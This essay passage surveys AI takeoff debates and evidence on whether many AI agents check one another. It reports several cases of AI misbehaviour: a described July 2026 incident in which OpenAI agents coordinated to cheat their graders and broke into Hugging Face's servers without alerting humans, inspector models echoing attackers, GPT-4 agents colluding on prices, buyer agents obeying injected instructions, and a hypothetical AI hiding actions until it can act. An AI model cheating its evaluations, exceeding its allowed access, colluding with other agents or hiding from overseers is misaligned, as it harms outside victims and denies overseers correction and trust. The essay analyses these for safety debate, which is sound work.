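Hanson has changed his mind less than Yudkowsky. He still judges AI mainly by the share of jobs it can do more cheaply than people. By that measure, he thinks AI could take a century to do most jobs, and he doesn't think it crazy that people will still be better at some jobs in 2100. He also argues that it is hard for a small part of the world to grow much faster than the whole for long. Hong's results partly support him, because the best models still fall short of an ordinary employee at one research institute.

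But jobs are a slow measure, because a company may need years to reorganise around a technology that already works, and governments can delay the change further. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expected the world economy to keep growing at its usual rate until AI suddenly destroyed it. Hanson's measure would give no warning of this, and it would look the same for decades if Hanson is right instead.

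Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has made the most successful version of the case for a gradual takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor as its main defender. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so this prediction can't be tested yet. But he also argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. The reports from Anthropic and OpenAI fit his description of the mediocre stage well.

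Gradual progress can still be fast. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third even while arguing against Yudkowsky. In November 2026 Zvi wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, and that Christiano had gone on a podcast to warn about the danger.

### Could near-equality end suddenly?

The leading companies are close together now, but a local takeoff could still happen later. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that nearly identical technologies can have completely different effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started working, it was almost complete but produced almost no power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but those prototypes did not simply fly 80 per cent more slowly. Chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment behind human intelligence but have not built spaceships.

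Christiano replied to the last example that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build machines. A small change could therefore make an enormous difference, because nothing had exploited it before. AI companies always look for changes that make their products more useful, so they should find the easy ones early, and AI should improve more smoothly.

His reply works well for abilities that customers pay for, such as programming, but less well for abilities that nobody wants to sell. One of Yudkowsky's examples was an AI that can hide its actions from its operators. If it expects to hide 95 per cent of what it does, it has reason to wait until it is confident of hiding everything, and then it can act. Competition between companies would do little to make that change more gradual, because none of them would advertise an AI that can hide most of its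 actions.

A sudden jump is not enough to put one project permanently ahead, though, because a rival whose reactor is one hour from completion needs only another hour. The lead depends on how much the leader can do in the meantime. Research automation could make that much more than it is today, so two companies could be level for years and then separate within weeks. Using the formula from the table, a company in which AI does 26 per cent of the research works only 8 per cent faster than one in which it does 20 per cent, but a company that has automated 99 per cent works ten times faster than one that has automated 90 per cent. In one month, the company at 99 per cent would do more than eight years of research at the old pace, while the company at 90 per cent would do ten months' worth.

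The formula leaves out limits on computing power, the main thing that might prevent this. If every new idea has to be tested on thousands of chips, a company with a hundred times as many ideas will soon be waiting for its computers. If the chips allowed research to go no more than three times faster, however much of it AI did, both companies would run into the same limit, and the one with more chips would gradually pull ahead. The danger of a sudden separation depends on how much progress AI researchers can make on the computers they already have, which Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about in 1998 when they discussed software on fixed hardware.

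The companies' near-equality is still some evidence for Hanson's view. It makes any one of them less likely to have a secret AI that is already improving itself rapidly, and it means that a takeoff starting soon would probably begin with several companies close to the threshold. But Yudkowsky originally estimated that the final step would take between an hour and a year. Because that step might take only three weeks, a lead that changes every seven weeks is little evidence about how it would go.

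A company that was pulling away from its rivals would have good reason to stop releasing its best models, since rivals can study and distil whatever it releases. Its public scores might then stay level with everyone else's, or fall behind, while its private lead grew. Outsiders would learn more from how much computing it kept for its own research, and how much of that research still needed people, than from its public scores.

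## Have many agents in fact checked one another?

Even if no company gets far ahead of its rivals, the decentralists still have to show that many AI agents would restrain one another. Their argument depends on four conditions: someone enforces the rules securely, the agents serve owners with different ends, no agent can overpower the rest, and trade is more profitable than theft. For decades nobody had agents capable enough to test this. Since 2025 researchers have run simulated markets of AI agents, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company. The agents mostly helped one another when they could have stopped one another.

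### A forecast about hacking

Peterson and colleagues expected software attacks to threaten secure enforcement before superhuman AI arrived. In 2017, well-funded attackers collected "zero-day" flaws, weaknesses in software that its makers don't yet know about, and saved them for later. Peterson and colleagues imagined attack software that would study a target while connected to it, find new flaws by itself and exploit them at once. They wrote that existing systems would not survive such software and that it was "likely to precede AGI", their term for AI that outperforms people at every intellectual task.

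They seem to have been right about the timing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's November 2025 estimate that this length was doubling every eight months, and its February 2026 estimate that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In a year, tasks get about 2.8 times longer at the first rate and 5.9 times longer at the second. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

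AI models also find flaws that nobody knew about. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* credits Mythos with identifying thousands of zero-day flaws in major operating systems. It also describes the security company Forescout's tests of 50 models. In 2025, 55 per cent of models failed at basic research into flaws and 93 per cent failed to develop a working attack. In 2026, every model could do the research, and half could produce a working attack on their own. Forescout sells protection against such attacks, but its results agree with AISI's.

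Existing systems have survived so far, so the other half of the forecast has not come true. Part of the reason may be that real targets are harder to attack than test ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in multi-step attacks, but AISI tests these on simulated networks that lack some of the protections of real ones. Defenders also have the same tools as attackers. AISI used frontier models to find mistakes in how its own cloud systems were set up, and got the most useful results where its staff put in the most work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told policymakers that agents able to find zero-day flaws benefit society when used responsibly but are dangerous when used maliciously.

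Defenders need time to use this advantage, because attackers can exploit a flaw until users install the fix. They may have less than half a year. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which anyone can download, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautioned that the gap doesn't show how soon downloadable models will match Mythos Preview.

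Peterson and colleagues wanted secure foundations to come first, but they did not. They thought most of the necessary techniques, including capability security, had existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but that nobody could afford to rebuild the world's software on them. They hoped that secure systems would grow inside the insecure ones and eventually replace them, as personal computers had replaced mainframes. In 2017 none of the projects they listed was widely used, and they thought a security measure that slowed software by even 3 per cent was unlikely to spread. Phones and web browsers now confine programs fairly tightly, but most laptops and servers still don't. The delay matters because ordinary software becomes less safe as attackers improve, whereas a system with a valid mathematical proof of security stays secure however intelligent the attacker is, provided that the hardware behaves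 as the proof assumes.

### AI agents as customers and sellers

The Hayekian argument for markets assumes that buyers can choose sensibly among sellers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents can do this in *Magentic Marketplace*. The team, mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. For example, if a customer wanted particular dishes and live music, her agent searched a directory, questioned some of the businesses, received offers and paid for one.

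A purchase was worth twice the average price of the requested items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. The customer's gain was this value minus the price she paid. If a meal costs $20 on average, a customer who gets everything she wanted for $18 gains $22. If she pays $18 but doesn't get the live music she required, she loses $18.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best total possible in the market when the agents received the three best matches for each request. Even when the agents had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models did better than a customer who bought the cheapest matching dishes and asked about nothing else.

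When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

Every model also tended to take the first offer. Agents accepted it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and usually ignored the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that replied fastest. Even in the least biased case, GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, agents accepted the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. In such a market, a restaurant earns more by replying faster than by cooking better. A race to reply first would waste effort, much as growing tall trunks does in Miller and Drexler's forest.

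Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat. Some descriptions contained fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never fell for these tricks. GPT-4o and two small open models often did, and the disguised instructions frequently led them to send all their payments to the cheating business.

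Miller and Drexler predicted that cheats would thrive in a new market and then lose their customers to honest sellers. The experiment can't test this because its agents did not learn from earlier purchases and had no records of who had cheated. It does show that the market would need such records, since some agents could not protect their owners without them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well choose better.

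### When sellers cooperate too well

In other experiments, the agents cooperated too much. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer asked GPT-4 agents to set prices for competing sellers over many rounds. They told each agent to seek long-term profit and never mentioned collusion. The agents could not talk to one another, but each saw its rival's past prices. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far they rose. Fish and colleagues examined the agents' written reasoning and found that fear of starting a price war was part of the cause. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin and colleagues found that language models selling several products divided the market, so that each dominated different goods.

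Tit for Tat explains why this happens. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 18 once, but its rival then cuts its own price and both earn 4 a round. Over ten rounds, keeping the price high earns 100 and undercutting earns 54 (18 + 9 × 4). Miller and Drexler relied on repeated dealings to make cheating unprofitable, but repeated dealings also make competition unprofitable, so customers pay higher prices.

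These sellers had opposed interests, which is one of the decentralists' conditions, but they still settled on an arrangement that suited both at someone else's expense. Laws against price-fixing mostly depend on finding an agreement between competitors. Here the agents neither exchanged messages nor received instructions to cooperate, so a regulator would have to judge them by their prices alone.

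### Google DeepMind's agent economies

In 2025 a group led by Nenad Tomašev at Google DeepMind proposed markets for AI agents that resemble the ones Miller and Drexler designed in 1988. *Virtual Agent Economies*, their first paper, calls such a market a "sandbox economy". The group classifies these economies by whether someone designed them or they grew unplanned, and by how easily events inside them can affect the human economy. They expect that without deliberate effort an unplanned economy with very weak boundaries will emerge, in which a crash among the agents could spread to the human economy.

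Tomašev and colleagues would use auctions to divide resources and settle conflicts between agents' goals, as the 1988 papers did for processor time. Their agents would carry credentials that other agents can check, which serve the same purpose as Miller and Drexler's reputation agencies and cash bonds. But Tomašev and colleagues also want the auctions to be fair to the people the agents act for, and suggest giving each person's agent an equal starting budget so that owners of cheap agents are not always outbid. They also propose "mission economies", markets set up to pursue a shared goal, whereas Miller and Drexler were content for a market to have no goal.

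In December 2025 Tomašev and colleagues followed this with *Distributional AGI Safety*, which argues that general intelligence may first appear in a network of limited agents with different skills, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. Miller and Drexler had the same idea in their civilisation in a box and found it reassuring, but Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would be testing the network, because companies test models one at a time. They propose a market inside a controlled boundary, with audits, reputations, human oversight, and circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges, which would halt trading when something goes wrong.

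The two groups differ most over that last part. In 2016 a thief exploited a mistake in an investment program on Ethereum, a network that runs programs on many computers so that no one party controls them, and took about $60 million. Ethereum's users changed the system's software to undo the theft. Peterson and colleagues called this "a terrible precedent", because people had overruled a system designed so that nobody could. Tomašev and colleagues would build the power to interrupt into their markets. This makes the markets easier to correct, but it gives whoever controls the circuit breaker a good deal of central power. Neither of their papers tests the design on real agents.

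### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart formed a society. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reconstructed these events in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

From 7 July OpenAI gave hacking exercises to tens of thousands of agents, each working on its own task. The designers of the exercises estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken by the permitted method. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered one another through an internal service they all used and began leaving messages there. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack that got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company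 that hosts AI models and data.

The agents attacked another company mainly to get information about the program that would score their work. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the program would check the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained by cheating. METR understands that OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed without the attack.

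They knew that this was outside their task, and some wrote that it was unethical. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. METR describes one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious. In another case, an agent asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to data. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first obeyed. So agents could restrain one another, but they seldom tried, and they didn't use the veto to stop the attack.

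None of the agents alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. A few reported problems on the message board instead, treating the other agents as the authority.

If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of warning somebody, the chance that none would do so would have been about 1 in 170,000. Even at a quarter of 1 per cent each, it would have been only 5 per cent. Either the agents were extremely unlikely to report or they all failed to for the same reasons. Adding more agents does not help much in either case. An easy way to contact a person might have helped more, and developers could provide one with little effort.

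### A team without a market

The agents organised themselves quickly. One became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and others acted as recruiters. The agents agreed on who owned a piece of shared work and on signals for "hold", "stop" and "veto". After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. The ownership, identities and rules against interference resemble those Miller and Drexler described.

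But the agents hardly ever traded. METR saw only a few explicit exchanges of favours and noticed no agent free-riding on the work of others. The agents shared their findings freely. Some even agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the group would learn something. Occasionally they agreed after other agents had pressured them. The group was one of Miller and Drexler's islands of central direction, with almost no trade around it.

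A defender of the agoric view can fairly say that nobody had set up an agoric system. One company ran all the agents. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of OpenAI's released model GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had no owners with opposed interests and no money to lose. They had little reason to compete, since one agent's success did not lower another's score. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which could explain why they took requests from strangers so readily. We can't infer from this case what agents from rival companies would do, particularly if each had something to protect.

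The attack is much stronger evidence against the idea that numbers alone bring safety. Sam Altman had said that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. In this case there were many AIs of roughly equal ability, and each could see what the others were doing. But nearly all of them were on the same side, so their equality did not produce a balance of power. Each agent also had a separate task, so separate tasks are evidently not enough to give copies of a model different goals.

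The attack also exposed a gap in capability security, which lets one agent pass its access to another. In July one agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and posted them for the other agents. Strict limits on each agent would have reduced what it could find, but agents that can communicate freely can pool their access. To prevent this, the designers would have had to notice that agents could also use the shared service to communicate.

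Hugging Face had no chance to offer the agents a trade. They weren't planning to deal with it again, most of their runs would end within days, and they had nothing to pay with. When a company starts agents for one exercise and then shuts them down, there are no later rounds in which a Tit for Tat player could punish them.

### AI as the inspector

Drexler's plan for AI systems to inspect one another required that they not share flaws. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and only six days at OpenAI to read them, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. These agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

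METR found these inspectors useful but unreliable. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and the inspector's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. METR never caught an inspector lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

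That is weak evidence about AI inspectors in general, because the investigators had little time to improve their instructions. But it does show how hard Drexler's condition is to meet. The only AI that METR mentions having for this work came from the same developer as the attackers. An investigator with models from several developers could at least have compared their answers.

### The people who could say no

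OpenAI noticed a problem before the attack and intervened, but failed to stop it. On 4 July its agents used the shared service so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI opened a security investigation, paused some evaluations and on 6 July switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the agents' messages. It approved a restart on 7 July. By the next evening agents had found one another again and set up the message board they used for the attack. OpenAI has also said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

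Hugging Face did stop the attack on itself by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they got in. Much of the activity had already died down by then, because a large share of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know. An ordinary company guarding its own property was a better check than any of the agents, though it acted only after the damage was done.

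The outside investigation came later and had no power to stop anything, but it made a good deal public. OpenAI let the investigators read transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that while drafting it kept in mind that a serious report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Needing an invitation gives investigators a reason to soften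 their criticism, which aviation accident investigators don't have because airlines must let them in.

The Decoder reported that METR wanted such investigations to cover whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the company's planned remedies would work. Both questions were outside the agreed scope. The public therefore learned in detail what the agents did but got no independent assessment of whether OpenAI had fixed the cause.

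Governments can demand what METR had to request, and courts can make a company pay for a break-in. Preventing another break-in depends on the powers of whoever inspects the models beforehand. OpenAI has proposed a stronger US government institution to evaluate frontier AI, but in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel quotes its plan as saying that the evaluator is "not to approve or block deployments", which he calls toothless. Such an evaluator could still warn customers and legislators, much as AISI does when it publishes its results. But it would lack the power to refuse, which the US Constitution, the model used by Peterson and colleagues, gives to separate bodies.

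Rival companies have even less power over one another's training. The Frontier Model Forum wants stronger channels for sharing information between companies and government, which would help possible victims prepare. But these channels would not let Anthropic or Google halt an OpenAI experiment, and the two companies might learn about one only when its agents reached their networks.

Goertzel favours a different remedy, AI that would run across many ordinary computers with no central owner. He is building it partly because he thinks capability reaches everyone within months, no matter who leads. He concedes that decentralisation rules out some dangers while allowing others. It might allow attacks like the one in July, which faded when the agents' runs ended and Hugging Face shut them out. On a network that nobody owns, there may be no one who can end the runs, and the victim would have to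 rely on its own defences.

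## How did the plan for one Friendly AI become a call to build none?

After Yudkowsky dropped the Sysop Scenario in December 2001, the Singularity Institute still meant to build an AI that nobody could stop, so it had to decide what goals to give it. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want. Twenty years later the institute, by then called MIRI, was asking governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. MIRI still believed that one superintelligence whose goals conflict with what people need would be enough to kill everyone, but it had stopped believing that anyone could build a good one in time.

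### What would the AI compute?

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says his "volition" is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

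The AI would answer much harder questions in the same way for everyone alive. It would model people's minds and estimate what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had spent years growing up together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but tells himself that Steve is dangerous. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own hatred. The AI would conclude that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

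The AI would then look for wishes that add up across humanity instead of cancelling out. It would give less weight to a wish if it couldn't predict what the person would decide, if the person's wishes contradicted each other, or if the person today would find the wish incomprehensible. A clear, strong wish could outweigh a vague one held by more people. In Yudkowsky's example, 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh 60 per cent. If the AI multiplied the number of people by the strength of their wish, the minority's wish would have to be more than six times as strong.

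Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky thought that if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, a young AI would have to ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

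Yudkowsky called all this an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that would first work out what should replace it. The answer might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. Within two days he decided that some of his rules would make the procedure too hard to replace, and he published the paper with both the rules and his second thoughts.

### Does that answer the charge of dictatorship?

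The Extropians had asked who would choose the rules that everyone else had to live under. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers must not, because they were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more say than anyone else. To test this, he imagined al-Qaeda members who were good enough programmers to build a Friendly AI and were afraid of getting it wrong. They would ignore his advice to build a secular AI, just as he would ignore their advice to obey the Qur'an. But each side would want the other to distrust its present opinions and consult all of humanity. Yudkowsky concluded that he should follow the advice he would give them. He also hoped that a procedure favouring nobody would give people less reason to fight over who built the AI.

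He also had a technical reason. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and a programmer who wrote down ten moral principles would leave the others out. The AI might then keep people safe at the cost of their liberty. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton 2010), a later paper on the same proposal, also preferred having a system discover people's considered goals to programming in one moral theory.

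This is a good answer to the fear that the builders would rule through their machine, but a much weaker one to the fear of the machine itself. The AI would still have power that nobody could resist, and its estimate of what people would want could override what they said they wanted. Yudkowsky thought humans should never treat each other this way. He wrote that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision should stand, because people are bad at guessing each other's deeper wishes and too eager to interfere. He expected a well-built AI to guess better and interfere less readily. But he also thought the AI would harm people if it argued with them or showed them its reasoning, since they might stop thinking for themselves. Under the Sysop, a dissenter could at least try to persuade the machine. Under this plan, the AI would already have estimated what a wiser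 version of the dissenter would want, and the dissenter could not check whether the estimate was right.

The proposal also let the extrapolated majority decide, which gave up the guarantee that had made the Sysop acceptable to libertarians, that nobody could touch you without your consent. Yudkowsky considered an AI that served each individual's wishes separately, but rejected it because the choice would be irreversible. Humanity acting together could later choose individual rights, but if the programmers began with individual rights, no group could ever change them. Also, a six-month-old baby's wishes, extrapolated alone, might not include growing up to be human.

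A reader named Christian Rovner was uncomfortable with this, and Yudkowsky admitted that Rovner had reason to be. If 80 per cent of people were selfish, they might vote to let anyone do anything with their own computers, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. Preventing such torture had been one of Yudkowsky's two main arguments for a Sysop. Yet he refused to write a ban on torture into the starting procedure. He thought that any programmer who fixed the outcome in advance was taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

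Yudkowsky instead proposed a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and answer only yes or no. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. After a no, the programmers could try another version, but he thought they should stop after about three, because someone who kept trying would end up choosing the future that suited them. The judge's job would be very hard. Yudkowsky pointed out that an American from 1800, even one who opposed slavery, would be horrified by much of the year 2000, including interracial marriage. A judge could veto a better world out of prejudice. The judge could also approve a terrible one because its justifications sounded wise, and after that approval no human would have a veto again.

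### A smaller job for the AI

Yudkowsky thought that choosing a goal was easier than building a machine that pursued the goal its designers had in mind. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Later he and others looked for a goal that would be easier to specify.

*Task-directed AGI*, an article on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky contributed to, describes an AI that carries out limited orders. If told to paint one car pink, it would paint that car and stop. It could ask its users what they meant, and it would need only enough power for the job. The article suggests that this might reduce the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". According to a comment on Wei Dai's essay *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), MIRI deliberately switched to this aim in about 2016. The limited AI would stabilize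 the world, and then a team of researchers, probably uploaded, would solve the full problem.

To make the world stable, the AI would have to perform a "pivotal act", something large enough to stop others from building a dangerous AI soon afterwards. Another commenter recalled that people at MIRI had discussed melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. When she suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars, they told her the act had to be much bigger. A task AI might understand far less about human values than the earlier designs, but its first task could still mean overpowering every other AI project in the world.

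A task AI would also bring back the problem that the 2004 proposal had tried to solve. An AI that acts on humanity's wishes gives its builders no special influence after launch, whereas a task AI does what its users tell it. Arbital concedes that this tempts the users for as long as they have the AI. If it can disable every rival project, they could use it to rule, and having many other AI companies wouldn't help once it had melted their chips.

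The safety researcher Paul Christiano objected to the design in the discussion below the article. He argued that an AI that has to ask people about every long-term decision would soon become impractical, and would be at a great disadvantage to one that predicted their answers. Yudkowsky thought that predicting human judgement in general was probably much harder than getting an AI to make a burrito without serious side effects. Even if Yudkowsky was right, Christiano's objection matters in a world of many AIs, because companies whose AI kept stopping to ask questions would lose business to companies whose AI did not. A careful design might therefore survive only if its owners could stop the competition.

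### Losing confidence in alignment

In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant raised a similar worry, that the quickest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", very different from anything an engineer would design for safety from the start. Machine learning did take over the field, and a team trying to build something more transparent would have started well behind.

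*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) describes the institute's own attempt. MIRI began a new programme of engineering-heavy research in 2017, and by December 2020 its leaders said it had "largely failed". A year later, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. The capabilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then surprised some staff. When MIRI polled its researchers in autumn 2023 on how far away human-level AI was, the median estimate was nine years.

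In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the reaction was more sympathetic than MIRI had predicted. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The US Senate majority leader opened a forum by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI moved policy and communication ahead of research, a change that its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributed to growing pessimism about alignment and relatively more hope for a treaty. It still thought these efforts very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of looked worse. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI (2024) gave its objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

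Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a note she added to the strategy update. She wrote that research was still what MIRI did best, and that evidence aimed at companies and government scientists would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A commenter questioned MIRI's pessimism about alignment, arguing that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. This is a fair criticism of giving up on alignment for good, but it is less persuasive against a delay, which would give researchers more time to find a new approach.

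MIRI did not want the halt to last forever, and said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares thought people should first make themselves more intelligent, perhaps by uploading, and leave alignment to those enhanced people. Eugene Leitl had proposed something very similar on the Extropians list in 2002. Yudkowsky objected then that such an attempt would slow democracies before rogue states, an objection he now needs to answer himself.

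Wei Dai, who had argued against the Institute's plan since 2004, thinks it was a bad plan even given what people knew then. In his view, a small team could never be confident it had found every hidden danger. It would either be too cautious to switch the AI on, making the plan pointless, or recklessly switch it on anyway. Success would have given a few people power over the world, and most of the world would have refused them that power if asked. Dai also thinks the plan encouraged others to join the race. Shane Legg learned about the idea of human-level AI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel.

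A commenter who was partly playing devil's advocate replied that Yudkowsky's talks and introductions were separate from his plan to build an AI, and that DeepMind's founders were hardly racing to beat MIRI. He also thought that anyone who builds a superintelligence, even a large international project, will face the same hidden dangers and hold the same power. Another, who had spent years around MIRI's researchers, said that in that time their main plan had not been to build the AI themselves. The commenters who defended the old plan mostly called it the least bad option, and MIRI now defends the ban the same way.

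### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that companies train AI systems without designing or understanding the resulting goals. A system can behave well in training and still pursue other goals once it has more options, and a superintelligence could achieve almost any goal more easily by taking the resources that people need to live. The argument does not depend on who builds the AI or how good their intentions are. Den Otter had made a similar point to Yudkowsky in 2000.

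In 2001 Yudkowsky feared that one aggressor would appear among many mostly good superintelligences. His solution was to make sure that a good one came first and stopped the rest. By 2025 he thought that any superintelligence built with current methods would be an aggressor. If that is right, neither a Sysop nor a balance of power can help, and the only safe choice is to stop trying to build one.

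The book therefore calls for an international ban. Governments would jointly monitor the most powerful chips, and the limit for anyone unmonitored could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. If governments won't agree to a ban yet, MIRI wants them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt a project or the whole field later. A decentralist might accept an off switch more readily than a ban, although whoever controls the switch would have considerable power even without using it.

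### Miller and Yudkowsky in 2025

Christine Peterson moderated a four-hour conversation between Mark Miller and Yudkowsky for Foresight, and a recording was online by 5 September 2025. According to a summary quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* (2025), Yudkowsky wants a treaty that bans anyone from building a superintelligence. Miller argues that such a pause would make a superintelligent singleton more likely, and he considers this the greatest danger. This summary is secondhand and may leave out qualifications that Miller would make. Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller* says more generally that Miller advocates spreading power out and preserving human institutions as AI develops.

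Judging by the list of topics, the two seem to have spent much of their time on the old question of whether humans would be safe among many AIs. The chapters on coalitions, excluding humans from them, and bargaining power together last about half an hour. The chapter on delaying superintelligence lasts less than four minutes, and one on nuclear weapons and the spread of AI lasts about eleven.

They also discussed seL4 and Rowhammer, which show what capability security can and can't do. seL4 is the core of an operating system, and its developers have a computer-checked proof that its code meets its specification. Rowhammer is an attack that reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. The proof doesn't prevent this, because it holds only if memory keeps its contents. A superintelligence would have good reason to look for more flaws of this kind.

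Four months later, Yudkowsky argued with some of his oldest opponents at a meeting of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+. Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More also took part. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Yudkowsky maintained that everyone will die if anyone builds a "black-box superintelligence", one whose workings nobody understands. More replied that too much caution also causes existential harm. Sandberg thought the risks were real but that several layers of imperfect defences might be enough, a view consistent with what he told the Extropians in 2001.

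A rough calculation shows how strong More's point is. About 60 million people die each year, 0.7 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose a good superintelligence would end death, and only people alive today count. Then a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Anyone who thinks the danger is as great as Yudkowsky does will readily accept such a delay. Someone who puts the total risk at 2 per cent would accept only a short delay, even if it removed the whole risk.

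### Could rival states enforce a ban?

If enforcing the ban required a world government, Yudkowsky would be asking for the kind of singleton that Miller fears. Arms control suggests that rivals can uphold some bans without one. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. Neither could give the other orders, but each kept to the treaty, partly because it could see what the other was doing and could rearm if the other cheated.

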